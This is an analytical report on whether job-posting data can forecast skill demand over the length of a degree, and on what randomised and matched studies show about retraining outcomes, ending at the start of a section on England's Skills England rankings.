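A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will look for a job in 2031, but job postings show what employers wanted last month. Analysts forecast demand for a skill by extrapolating from how often past postings mentioned it. Tests suggest that this can roughly predict demand for common skills, or across whole sectors, a few months ahead, but there is little evidence that it works over the length of a degree.

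### How a posting-based forecast is made

An analyst calculates a skill's monthly share of postings, or of all skill mentions, then fits a trend line or statistical model to these shares and extends it into future months. To test the method, the analyst forecasts the latest months using only the earlier ones and compares the forecasts with the actual shares.

*Forecasting Green Skill Demand in the Automotive Industry* (Butt, Arrazola and colleagues, 2026) gives enough monthly counts for one skill to try this by hand. From July 2024 to July 2025, the skill appeared 4, 14, 14, 4, 5, 9, 10, 17, 10, 10, 2 and 3 times in Mexican car-industry postings, with no data for February 2025. The table shows the last five months.

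| 2025 | Mentions of the skill | Mentions of all skills | Mentions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 17 | 27,289 | 6.2 |
| April | 10 | 23,161 | 4.3 |
| May | 10 | 24,205 | 4.1 |
| June | 2 | 2,963 | 6.7 |
| July | 3 | 9,245 | 3.2 |

Suppose the analyst holds back May, June and July to test a forecast. A straight line fitted to the nine earlier months is almost flat and predicts about 4.9 mentions per 10,000 in each of the three, with an average error of 1.4. Repeating April's figure is more accurate, with an average error of 1.2. Forecasters call a simple rule like this a naive benchmark, and a model is worth using only if it is more accurate than the benchmark.

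The example also shows how little information a rare skill provides. The skill's share rose in June even though its mentions fell from 10 to 2, because the researchers had far fewer postings that month. One more mention would have raised the June figure from 6.7 to 10.1.

A more complex model cannot make up for too little data. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) forecasts demand for five groups of skills with ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors. It uses yearly counts from 2018 to 2025, which gives only eight data points per group. One of its two model versions estimates four coefficients, and usually also an average level and the amount of random variation. With six unknowns and eight observations, a model can fit past counts closely and still forecast poorly.

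Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, did include a naive benchmark, the average of the three most recent observations. They gave three language models data up to 2023 on US job postings in 55 sectors and asked them to forecast 2024 and 2025. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the published average squared error) on an index where February 2020 is 100.

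| | Quarterly forecasts | Yearly forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last three observations | 23 points | 39 points |
| Best language model | 35 points | 26 points |

The simple average was the most accurate method on quarterly data but not on yearly data, probably because three years of history included the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. Newer language models might do better, but 2024 and 2025 would not be a fair test because their training data may include the outcomes. Even the best result here is a rough guide, since a typical error of 23 points means forecasting 77 or 123 for a sector that turns out to be at 100. Demand for a single skill is harder to predict than total postings in a sector.

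### Green skills in the Mexican car industry

Butt and colleagues attempted the harder task, using postings for seven carmakers, including Nissan, Volkswagen and Tesla, collected from three job sites. A language model extracted 204,373 mentions of skills, of which 8,576 matched one of 274 green skills in the EU's ESCO taxonomy. These green skills were mentioned an average of 31 times each over the whole period, but a few common ones account for most of the matches.

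The team tested 15 forecasting models, using four or six months of data to predict the next three. The best were transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. These are some of the models' errors with four months of data.

| Model | Type | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer | Transformer | 56% |
| FEDformer | Transformer | 56% |
| LSTM | Older neural network | 65% |
| DLinear | Linear | 83% |

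This measure is usually defined as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, divided by the average of the two. An error of 56 percent is like forecasting 40 mentions of a skill that then gets 71. The average error across skills counts rare skills as heavily as common ones, so it makes the forecasts look worse than they are for the skills employers ask for most. FEDformer's average error in a skill's share of mentions was 0.000025, about a sixth of the average share.

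That second figure may be too good. In June 2025 a single mention of a skill amounted to a share of 0.00034, or 13 times FEDformer's average error, so a model without June's data could hardly have been so accurate. Butt and colleagues do not report which months they held back, and their evaluation formula covers every stretch of the data, so the errors may partly measure how well the models reproduced months they had trained on. Twelve months contain only six stretches long enough for four months of input and three of forecast, and these overlap heavily. The study also has no naive benchmark, so it is unclear whether the best model would beat repeating last month's figure.

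The team then used the three best models to project demand six months ahead and sorted the skills into four categories. "Star" skills have high growth in both absolute and percentage terms, "emerging" skills only in percentage terms, and "stable" skills only in absolute terms, while the rest are "declining". Skills such as assessing hydrogen production and designing geothermal systems had the fastest percentage growth.

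The method does not fully support these labels. The team defines high growth as the top quarter of skills, so each model will label 69 skills as having high percentage growth even if demand for every skill is falling. A skill labelled "declining" may be growing, only more slowly than the top quarter. Butt and colleagues take the similar category sizes across the three models as a sign of robustness, but the top-quarter rule largely guarantees similar sizes.

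Some of the skills are also odd for carmakers. "Monitor ingredient storage" was among the most common, and "inspect offshore constructions" among the fastest-growing. The software may have matched ordinary warehouse and inspection work to the nearest green label. If so, the models were forecasting demand for mislabelled skills.

One year of data can show what these seven companies ask for most, which is efficient logistics and environmental monitoring, but it can't separate a trend from a seasonal pattern because only July appears twice. The team acknowledges this limit but still recommends that policymakers direct training investment towards the emerging skills. A technical college would need much better evidence before it opened a hydrogen course. It would also need a longer forecast, since six months may not be enough time even to design the course.

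### Postings that ran ahead of official standards

The best evidence that postings can forecast skills comes from China. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, analysed 14 million postings by listed companies and their subsidiaries from 2018 to 2022. They tested whether firms with more AI expertise, measured by AI patents, ask for skills before official descriptions of an occupation include them.

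The researchers linked the tasks in O\*NET to skills in ESCO, first using the 2018 editions and then the 2022 editions. They called a skill "forward-looking" if it belonged to an occupation in 2022 but not in 2018. Suppose the tasks for market research analysts involved data visualisation in 2022 but not in 2018. A firm that asked for data visualisation in its 2019 postings for analysts would have listed one forward-looking skill.

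Firms with more AI patents listed more of these skills. According to the paper, 150 additional patents were associated with about 1.2 more forward-looking skills per occupation and year. But the paper's interpretation of its coefficients is inconsistent. Under the interpretation it uses for the clarity of postings, the increase would be less than 0.01 of a skill.

Even the larger effect would not show that postings predict future needs. O\*NET takes years to resurvey its occupations, so a task that first appears in the 2022 edition may have been ordinary work in 2018. In that case, the firms' postings were useful because they described existing work before O\*NET did, but they did not predict new work.

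The researchers also identified the forward-looking skills in hindsight. For example, if a planner in 2018 had found 100 skills in postings for analysts that were missing from the official description, and 4 of them had entered it four years later, the planner would have needed to know in 2018 which 4 to teach. The researchers do not report how many of the unlisted skills never became standard.

Firms with more AI patents also asked for more skills of every kind, and a longer list will include more skills that later become standard by chance. The share of forward-looking skills among the unlisted ones rose too, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. But the study's test for cause and effect, which uses differences in how strict patent examiners are, covers only the number of listed and unlisted skills, not the forward-looking share.

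A proper test would choose the skills by a fixed rule in 2018, publish the list, and later count both the hits and the misses. Until someone does this, the results support a more modest use that Chen, Sun and Yuan also suggest, which is to watch postings from technically advanced firms to update official standards sooner. The standards do need updating, since 46 percent of the occupations that they could match between the two editions of O\*NET had at least some change in their tasks within four years.

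### What extrapolation misses

New skills have no past demand from which to forecast. No postings mentioned ChatGPT in 2021, so no model could have used monthly counts of those mentions to predict the demand of 2023. Forecasting demand for a broader group of skills, such as machine learning, avoids this problem because the group has a longer record. But a college choosing which software to teach needs more detail than a forecast for the whole group provides.

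Skill lists cause a further delay, because their editors usually add a skill after employers have started asking for it. A forecast based on a fixed list can therefore rank known skills but not identify new ones. The ESCO list in the Mexican study, for example, has 386 green skills. If carmakers began to need a battery technique that is not on the list, the software would discard the technique or file it under the nearest label.

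Postings also change with the business cycle. US employers asked for more education and experience during the Great Recession, according to research that Chen, Sun and Yuan cite. Suppose the share of postings that require a degree rises from 30 to 40 percent during a two-year recession. Extending that trend in a straight line would give a forecast of 60 percent four years later, but the share might return to 30 percent in a recovery. Demand for AI skills can also reverse sharply, as it did in Canada after 2021.

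The skills listed in a posting may also differ from those the job requires. In the Chinese data, firms with more AI patents described the same occupation more consistently and less vaguely. Chen, Sun and Yuan conclude that some of the apparent growth in skill demand may come from firms describing their needs better. A forecaster who extended such a trend would mistake clearer descriptions for changes in the work. Postings may also not show real changes, because employers can redesign jobs without advertising them.

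### When everyone follows the same forecast

An accurate forecast can still lead to bad decisions if too many people act on it. If postings suggest that a region will need 200 more data analysts, and each of five colleges adds 200 places, the region will have 800 more places than it needs.

Freeman (1976) described a similar problem in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*. Training an engineer takes about four years, so the supply of graduates cannot respond at once to a sudden rise in demand. Salaries jump, which attracts more students. When those students graduate, salaries fall and fewer people choose the subject, which leads to the next shortage. On a graph of supply and demand, the path of salaries and graduate numbers looks like a cobweb. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) gives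 the founding of NASA in 1958 as an example of a shock that could start such a cycle.

Suppose employers hire 1,000 new engineers a year at a starting salary of $60,000. For each $1,000 the salary rises, employers want 20 fewer engineers, and 10 more students choose engineering. Then a new industry increases demand by 300 engineers at every salary.

| Year | New graduates | Starting salary | Students who enrol |
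|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $75,000 | 1,150 |
| 4 | 1,150 | $67,500 | 1,075 |
| 8 | 1,075 | $71,250 | 1,113 |
| 12 | 1,113 | $69,400 | 1,094 |

In year 0 there are still only 1,000 graduates, so the salary rises by $15,000 to $75,000, at which employers want only 1,000. This attracts 1,150 students who expect to earn $75,000, but the salary is only $67,500 when they graduate. Each swing is half the size of the one before, and the salary settles at $70,000 with 1,100 graduates. The swings shrink because students respond half as strongly to salaries as employers do. If students responded more strongly than employers, each swing would be larger than the last.

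There is good evidence that engineering students respond to the job market. A later thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, reproduced Freeman's results for 1948 to 1972 and found that the model also tracked enrolment up to 1986. Students may be less short-sighted than the cobweb model implies, however. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrolment was remarkably sensitive to career prospects, and that a model in which students are partly forward-looking fits the data reasonably well. Students who see a glut coming will avoid the subject, so the swings will be smaller.

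Other sources of workers also reduce the swings. The National Academy of Engineering points out that employers can recruit engineers from abroad in about a year instead of four. Kuehn and Salzman note that most labour markets do not have such cycles. Engineering does because its training is long and tightly prescribed and employers cannot easily find substitutes for engineers. The danger of such cycles is therefore greatest for long specialist degrees and much smaller for a ten-week course.

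Using job postings to plan training could make a glut of trained workers less likely or more likely. Postings may respond to changing demand sooner than salaries do, which would give students earlier warning. But they don't show how many people are already training for the same jobs, so a planner who wants to avoid a glut needs to compare the forecast with current enrolments, including those at other colleges.

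### Computing students since 2021

A student who began a computing degree in autumn 2021, during the technology hiring boom, graduated in spring 2025 into a much weaker market. By July 2025, employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, according to the first edition of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

Students kept enrolling in computer science after the boom had ended. *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that computer science enrolment at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell by 17 percent to 555 in 2025. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 current final-year students are majoring in the subject, compared with 34 in the year below. *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford* (Bensen, 2026) reports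 that Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 percent.

A general fall in student numbers does not explain this. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that US undergraduate enrolment rose by 1.3 percent in the year to spring 2026, and its *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows a further rise of 0.6 percent. Three universities cannot represent the whole country, but *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (ABC News, 2026) also reports that computer science enrolment is declining and hiring of entry-level developers has slowed.

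Total enrolment is a slow indicator of what students want, because it combines several years of entrants. Suppose a four-year course admits 110 students in 2019, then 120, 150, 160, 150 and 140 in the following years. New entrants peak in 2022, but total enrolment keeps growing, from 540 that year to 600 in 2024. A college that hired more lecturers in 2024 because its classrooms were full would have been responding to choices students made up to three years earlier.

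The pattern resembles the first half of a cobweb, with two differences. The delay may be shorter than four years, because many US students choose their major late (at Carleton, by the end of their second year). The glut in a cobweb comes from extra graduates, but here demand for beginners fell as well. Base pay has changed little in the payroll data, so young developers seem to have suffered more from a lack of jobs than from lower salaries.

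The second half of the cycle would be a shortage. The 34 Carleton students will graduate in 2028, and they will have fewer competitors if demand for junior developers has recovered by then, but their small numbers won't help them much if AI has permanently reduced that demand. A cobweb model cannot predict which will happen, because it takes the level of demand as given.

### Skills that lose value quickly

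*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) used online postings to measure how much the skills required in each US occupation changed between 2007 and 2019. It found that graduates in technology-intensive subjects, such as computer science and engineering, start with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but that this advantage shrinks quickly. An earlier version of the study estimated that the advantage for applied technical degrees falls by more than half within ten years.

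They explain this as a race between learning and obsolescence. Workers become more valuable as they gain experience, but in fast-changing occupations some of what they know stops being useful, and new graduates arrive with the latest skills. Many technical graduates then move into occupations that change more slowly. The pay gap could also narrow because graduates in other subjects catch up through promotion or further study, so lost skills may not explain the whole fall.

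Training planners will therefore find skills hardest to forecast in the subjects where a forecast would be most useful. A skill with fast-growing demand may be worth teaching even if it stays useful for only five years, provided students learn it near the end of a course that also teaches them something longer-lasting.

AI is changing faster than any course. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measure AI systems by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. They found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

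If the trend held, the time horizon would double ten times during a three-year course, rising from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours, or 13 years of full-time work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The trend up to now is therefore fairly secure, but nobody knows whether it will last another three years.

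Like an exposure score, the time horizon measures what AI can do, which doesn't by itself show what employers will ask people to do. If AI takes over most programming, employers might want fewer programmers, or they might order much more software and need more people to specify and check it.

Applying the doubling time to postings gives an impossible result. In 2025, 2.6 percent of US postings named an AI skill by the narrower of the two main measures. If that share doubled every 3.6 months, it would pass 100 percent in less than two years.

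The tasks are also a narrow selection. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes METR's measure as based on software tasks, and finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress is also less impressive on work that computers cannot easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. A planner can reasonably conclude from the trend that instructions for using today's AI tools will soon be out of date, but cannot use it to choose between a course in accounting and one in nursing.

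### Official projections and the horizon of each method

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics looks much further ahead, projecting employment over ten years. It starts from the size of the workforce and the economy, divides future employment among industries, and then estimates which occupations each industry will employ. The projections include openings created by growth and by people retiring or changing occupation. The Bureau assumes an economy near full employment, so it does not try to predict recessions.

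That assumption can lead to large errors. In 2007 the Bureau projected that US employment would grow by 15.6 million between 2006 and 2016, to 166.2 million. After the Great Recession, employment in 2016 was about 156.1 million, so it had grown by roughly a third of the projected amount. A college that used the projection to plan its total number of places would have been far too optimistic.

Official employment projections have been tested against actual outcomes, while most posting-based forecasts have not. In *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, Wyatt (2010) found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections were more accurate than naive alternatives, although they missed the effects of the housing bubble and rising oil prices.

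The projections are by occupation, which can hide details that matter when planning a course. For 2024 to 2034, they show employment falling by 6 percent for computer programmers and growing by 15 percent for software developers and testers. A computing degree can lead to either job, and AI may change how work is divided between them well before 2034.

| Source | Useful horizon | Detail it can support |
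|---|---|---|
| Recent postings | The present and the next few months | Particular software and certificates, by region |
| Models that extend postings | A few months, perhaps a year | Common skills and broad groups, if the model beats a naive benchmark |
| Official projections | About ten years | Occupations and their approximate growth, without particular tools |

Planners cannot use any of these sources to predict which particular skills employers will want in three to five years, when most of today's new students will graduate. A college in Columbus that is considering a degree in data analysis could use official projections to judge whether the occupation is likely to be large enough, and recent postings to choose the software for the final year. It would need some other basis for choosing the content of the first two years, such as statistics and clear writing.

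## Does retraining work for the workers concerned?

Job postings can help identify skills worth teaching, but it takes an evaluation to tell whether a particular course gets people hired or raises their pay. Even if every employer in Columbus wanted Python, a Python course there could fail to help its students, either because employers chose applicants with more experience or because the students would have found equally good jobs without it.

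In randomised trials, the best US training programmes raised low-paid workers' earnings by about a third for several years. Others made no detectable difference.

### What would have happened without the course

People often enrol in training after losing a job or some of their hours, so their earnings would probably have recovered somewhat without it. Suppose a bookkeeper usually earns $10,000 a quarter, but her hours fall and she earns only $7,000 in the quarter before she starts a course. Afterwards she earns $10,500 a quarter, a rise of $3,500. A similar bookkeeper who took no course went from $7,000 to $10,000 over the same period, so the course accounts for only $500 of the rise.

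Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether retraining works. The most reliable method is to offer places at random, so that those offered a place differ from the rest only by chance. Without random assignment, researchers look for untrained people who resemble the trainees, but they can match age or education much more easily than motivation.

### Workers from exposed occupations

The main source of public money for retraining in the United States is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). It pays for courses ranging from nursing degrees to data analysis with Python. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined about 23 million completed periods of participation and found that less than 5 percent included formal training. Most participants received only lighter help, such as careers advice and job matching.

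In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) used this difference to estimate what training adds. They matched people in 108,215 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only help with their job search. The two people in each pair left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group and had similar AI exposure. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on characteristics such as age, education and location, then compared earnings within each pair for three quarters after the programme.

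Trainees from occupations with above-average AI exposure earned about $1,470, or roughly 14 percent, more per quarter than their matches, in 2010 prices. This gain was about 25 percent smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations, but still large for a public programme.

Trainees who aimed for a highly exposed occupation had a smaller gain, about $1,040 per quarter. Hyman and colleagues describe this as a 29 percent penalty for targeting "AI-intensive" work. Here "AI-intensive" means exposed to AI, not requiring AI skills. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks are among the most exposed workers in their data, so a warehouse worker who trains as an office clerk counts as moving into AI-intensive work. The penalty therefore doesn't show that courses in machine learning pay badly, and it doesn't contradict the wage premium for AI skills in job postings.

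In a revised version of the study that extends the records to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI.

The study also classifies 25 to 40 percent of occupations as "AI retrainable", meaning that people who trained after leaving those occupations moved, on average, into work that was both better paid and more exposed than the work their matches found. Even if training had no effect, about half of occupations would come out ahead on pay by chance and about half on exposure, so about a quarter would come out ahead on both if the two were unrelated.

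### How far to trust the matched comparison

Caseworkers decide who can enter WIOA training. Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes entry partly random, but caseworkers might equally choose the people most likely to succeed. The study is more credible because trainees and the workers they were matched with had similar earnings before the programme, even though they were not matched on earnings. However, Jacobs and Canedy report that earlier randomised trials of US programmes found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings, which counts against the study.

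Only 22 percent of training periods in the data have complete occupation codes. The main results cover only people with earnings in every quarter observed, though including people without earnings in some quarters barely changed the estimates. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025), Ni, one of the four economists, warns against concluding that everyone should join a training programme, because most people in these records were displaced workers with lower incomes.

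Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the same programme. They score each participant from −1 to 1, with half the score based on the change in pay and half on whether the new job is less routine. They included routineness because routine work was most at risk from automation in the years they studied. Among trainees, 61 percent had a positive score, compared with 58 percent of people who received no training. About three-quarters of trainees earned more than before, but only 39 percent moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29 percent to jobs with less routine manual work.

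They also find that 45 percent of participants returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. But most participants received no training, so these figures are weak evidence about courses. Those who did train often changed occupation. After the programme, 16 percent of trainees drove heavy lorries and about 10 percent were nurses, whereas customer service and cashier jobs had been the most common before it. Driving and nursing both require a licence, and much of the work is hard for a chatbot to do.

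The two studies' findings for recent years seem to conflict. Jacobs and Canedy find that the share of participants with a positive score fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023, while Hyman and colleagues find rising gains from training. Both could be right, because the first study compares participants with their own past and the second compares trainees with untrained people. If pay after inflation fell for nearly everyone but fell less for trainees, outcomes would worsen while the benefit of training grew.

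### Programmes that train for one sector

The strongest evidence that training can raise pay comes from programmes that prepare people for jobs in a particular sector, such as information technology or health care. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants. Most participants were Black or Hispanic adults on low incomes who had finished high school but had no degree.

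One of these evaluations, WorkAdvance, tested the same model at four organisations. Staff screened applicants for basic reading and maths skills and motivation. Those who passed entered a lottery for places, so the screening cannot explain why people with a place did better than those without one. However, the results apply only to people who could pass the screening.

Participants learned how to apply for and keep a job, then took a course in skills for the chosen sector, which usually led to a recognised certificate. Staff worked with local employers to find vacancies and stayed in touch after participants started work to help with any problems. The table shows average yearly earnings in the second and third years after the lottery.

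| Organisation | Sector | Earnings without a place | Gain from the offer of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | Information technology | $15,769 | $4,877 (31%) |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | $12,309 | $1,532 (12%) |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transport, manufacturing | $15,167 | $870 (6%) |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Environmental clean-up, pest control | $15,659 | −$90 (−1%) |
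| All four | | $14,636 | $1,965 (13%) |

The gains are statistically significant only at Per Scholas and for all four organisations together. The figures include people who won a place but did not finish, so the gain for those who completed the course may be larger.

Most of the increase came from better jobs rather than more work. The offer of a place raised total earnings by 13 percent but the number of quarters with any earnings by only 5 percent. The Per Scholas programme cost $4,459 more per person than the services the comparison group used, and participants earned $28,661 more over five years.

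Two other programmes produced large, lasting earnings gains. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and a six-month internship, often at a large company. In the fifth year after the lottery, their earnings were 34 percent higher than those of the comparison group. Project Quest, in San Antonio, supports people through one to three years of community college, mainly for health care jobs. Its students earned slightly less than the comparison group for two years, but 15 percent more in the eleventh.

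### Why many programmes gain less

The choice of sector explains much of the difference between the four WorkAdvance organisations. The most common job among Per Scholas participants who entered the sector was computer support, which paid an average of about $49,000 a year nationally. At Towards Employment it was personal care, which paid about $13,000. St. Nick's Alliance got more people into its chosen sector, but jobs there paid about the same as the jobs they would otherwise have had. A count of postings could not have revealed this problem, because employers can advertise many jobs that pay no better than the ones people already have.

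A programme can also show no effect because the comparison group finds training elsewhere. Katz and colleagues describe three later health care programmes, with courses of six to eight months, that had no detectable effect on earnings after three years. People who were offered a place received little more training than those who weren't, and the programmes seem to have prepared them for lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did. These programmes added little to what was already available, so the results don't show that health care training is worthless.

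Help finding a job probably isn't enough by itself. The Tulsa and Ohio organisations at first tried to place about half their participants in jobs before training them. Staff thought this worked poorly and largely abandoned it, and the gains were larger for people who joined later. But the organisations also had more experience by then, and the difference in gains could be due to chance.

Katz and colleagues point out that workers may leave for a competitor once trained, which helps explain why employers don't provide such courses despite their high returns. The same risk discourages firms from hiring beginners. A certificate that many employers recognise helps the worker but increases the firm's risk by making it easier to leave. This is a reason for public or charitable funding of general skills, and a weaker one for funding courses designed around one company's software.

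### Certificates, apprenticeships and online courses

Earning a certificate does not guarantee higher pay. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised the share of people with a certificate by 55 percentage points and raised earnings by 28 percent in the second year. A health care programme at Pima Community College in Arizona also greatly increased the number of people with qualifications, but it had no detectable effect on earnings by the third year. Its courses were longer, so gains may have come later, as they did at Project Quest.

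Returns to retraining also depend on the provider. Katz and colleagues cite evidence of high returns to community college courses in fields such as nursing, where colleges used lotteries to allocate places. By contrast, the growing number of students who enrolled at private, for-profit colleges in the 2000s seem to have had low or even negative returns.

The WIOA records give mixed evidence on apprenticeships. Jacobs and Canedy find that 71 percent of registered apprentices had a positive score, compared with 58 percent of people who received no training, but the average score for the change in pay was 0.10 in both groups. Apprentices were therefore more likely to improve their position but did not gain more on average. They also have an employer from the start, while many other trainees are still looking for one.

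Short courses in job readiness had an even higher success rate, 73 percent. But the study could calculate a score for only 2 percent of the 2,812 people who took them, or about 56 people, so a training board should not choose courses based on that rate.

There is less evidence on online courses. Per Scholas and Year Up moved their teaching online during the pandemic, and Katz and colleagues list the effectiveness of remote versions as an open question. A course that someone takes alone at home also lacks the screening, employer contacts and support after hiring that the successful programmes included, so the one-third increase in earnings at Per Scholas is not a reason to expect the same from such a course.

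The sector trials began long before ChatGPT, so none of them tested a course in generative AI, and the experiment with invented CVs did not measure pay. A college with more applicants than places could test whether an AI course raises pay by allocating places by lottery, then comparing the earnings of applicants who did and did not get a place over several years.

### How long the gains take to appear

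Evaluations that stop too early can miss the benefits of training. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies of programmes for jobseekers around the world. About half of the estimates were for training, and the rest were for other measures such as job-search help and subsidised jobs. The table shows the effect on the share of participants in work, and how many estimates, whatever outcome they measured, were clearly positive.

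| Time since the programme ended | Average effect on employment | Median effect | Estimates that were significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 1.6 points | 1.0 points | 40% |
| 1 to 2 years | 5.4 points | 3.0 points | 52% |
| More than 2 years | 8.7 points | 4.9 points | 61% |

Training is slow to show results because people in class have less time to look for work. Help with job search has about the same effect in the short run as in the long run, since it gets people into work sooner but teaches them little.

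The table overstates how long the gains keep growing, because researchers followed programmes for different lengths of time. When Card and colleagues compared results for the same programme and group of participants, the average effect rose between the first and second years but not after that. A training board would probably underrate a course if it judged it after six months, but would have a fair idea of its value after two years.

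The average gains were larger for women and the long-term unemployed, and smaller for young people and older workers. Year Up, a programme for young people, did much better than the average, but it was unusually intensive and had a net cost of about $23,000 per person.

### From high-carbon to green jobs

Few workers move directly from high-carbon to green jobs. Curtis, O'Kane and Park (*Workers and the Green-Energy Transition*, 2023) studied about 300 million job changes in the online profiles of 130 million US workers. Fewer than 1 percent of workers who left a carbon-intensive job moved to a green one. The rate was rising rapidly, however, according to a summary by Penn's School of Social Policy & Practice. Fredriksson also finds in US survey data that such moves are rare.

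The low figure does not by itself show that workers lack the skills for green jobs. Low-carbon jobs made up just under 1 percent of US postings in the 2010s, so workers choosing new jobs at random would have moved into them about as rarely as these workers did. Definitions differ between studies, but there were clearly too few green jobs to employ most of the people leaving carbon-intensive work, and retraining cannot solve that shortage.

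Location affects what these workers do instead. In some states, more than half of those who left a carbon-intensive job moved to another carbon-intensive job. Renewable energy jobs tend to be near fossil fuel jobs, as earlier studies found, but taking one can still require a long daily drive or a move. A worker who owns a house in a town where house prices are falling may be unable to afford to move, regardless of what training a local college offers.

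Older workers and those without a college education were less likely to move to green jobs and more likely to take another carbon-intensive job, take some other job or stop working. Age matters partly because older workers have less time to recover the cost of training. Suppose a course costs $10,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $2,000 a year. It pays for itself in five years, which makes it a good investment at 35 but a poor one at 62.

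High-carbon jobs carry a wage premium, which can discourage people of any age from leaving them. Job security seems to be less of an obstacle. Curtis and colleagues found that people stayed in green and carbon-intensive jobs for about the same length of time, after allowing for green jobs having started more recently.

### When employers hire few beginners

The clerical workers most at risk from AI differ in important ways from the people in the successful trials. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates that 6.1 million US workers are in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and where workers have little capacity to adapt to losing their jobs. Most are in clerical and administrative roles. A 55-year-old secretary could not join Year Up, which has an upper age limit of 24, and might not want to retrain as a lorry driver.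 In the WIOA records, 65 percent of participants aged 20 to 24 had a positive score, compared with 47 percent of those aged 60 to 64. Some of that difference would exist without any programme, because young people's pay usually rises faster.

It is also unclear whether training works as well when jobs are scarce. Hyman and colleagues find that the gains came mostly from recent years when employers were struggling to recruit. They suggest that employers then consider people they would normally reject, and that a completed course helps those people stand out. Card and colleagues instead find that programmes tend to have larger effects in recessions, particularly short ones.

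Timing may explain part of this disagreement. Card and colleagues mainly measure economic conditions during the programme, while Hyman and colleagues group people by the year they leave it, when they need a job. Someone who trains during a short recession may miss few opportunities and finish as employers start hiring again.

WorkAdvance gives some reason for optimism because its gains did not depend on an unusually strong labour market at the start. People joined between June 2011 and June 2013, when US unemployment was still above 7 percent. But they looked for work as the economy recovered and hiring improved. A lasting fall in demand for beginners would be harder for such a programme to overcome.

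The largest gains came from Per Scholas and Year Up, which prepared people for entry-level work in computer support, business and finance. Young people's employment has since fallen behind in these kinds of office jobs, which are exposed to AI. Even if a city copied either programme well today, employers might no longer want its graduates.

Scarce jobs also make it harder to know whether a trial's result would hold across a whole city. As with the invented CVs, trained applicants may only be taking jobs that others would have got. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment with help for young jobseekers in which this displacement was substantial where unemployment was high, but not where it was low.

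Sector programmes can reduce displacement by training people for jobs that employers struggle to fill, because each hire then fills a vacancy that might have stayed empty. To do this, they have to update their courses when demand changes. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s, then moved to a wider range of IT skills. It raised second-year earnings by 35 percent in the first trial and 26 percent in the second. Its record suggests a programme with close ties to employers can survive a change in technology, provided those employers are still willing to hire beginners for some kind of work.

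## How do governments and educators use posting evidence, and what do they disagree about?

Governments use job postings to help decide which occupations to fund training for and which skills courses should cover. Officials usually combine postings with wage data, employment projections and employers' advice, and in England ministers can overrule the result. Policymakers disagree mainly about how closely training should follow what employers ask for now and whether more training is the right response if employers are hiring fewer beginners.

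### From advertisements to apprenticeships in England

Skills England, the government's skills agency, ranks occupations by how much employers want workers. *Occupations in demand in 2025* (Bowley, 2025) combines five measures, including wage growth and the number of online advertisements relative to the size of the workforce. It places 62 of 368 occupations in "critical" demand, among them radiographers, senior care workers and IT business analysts, and another 125 in "elevated" demand. Since these two groups contain just over half of all occupations, only the critical group narrows the choice much. The agency also changed its method after 2024, so nobody can yet compare two years to see whether high demand lasted.

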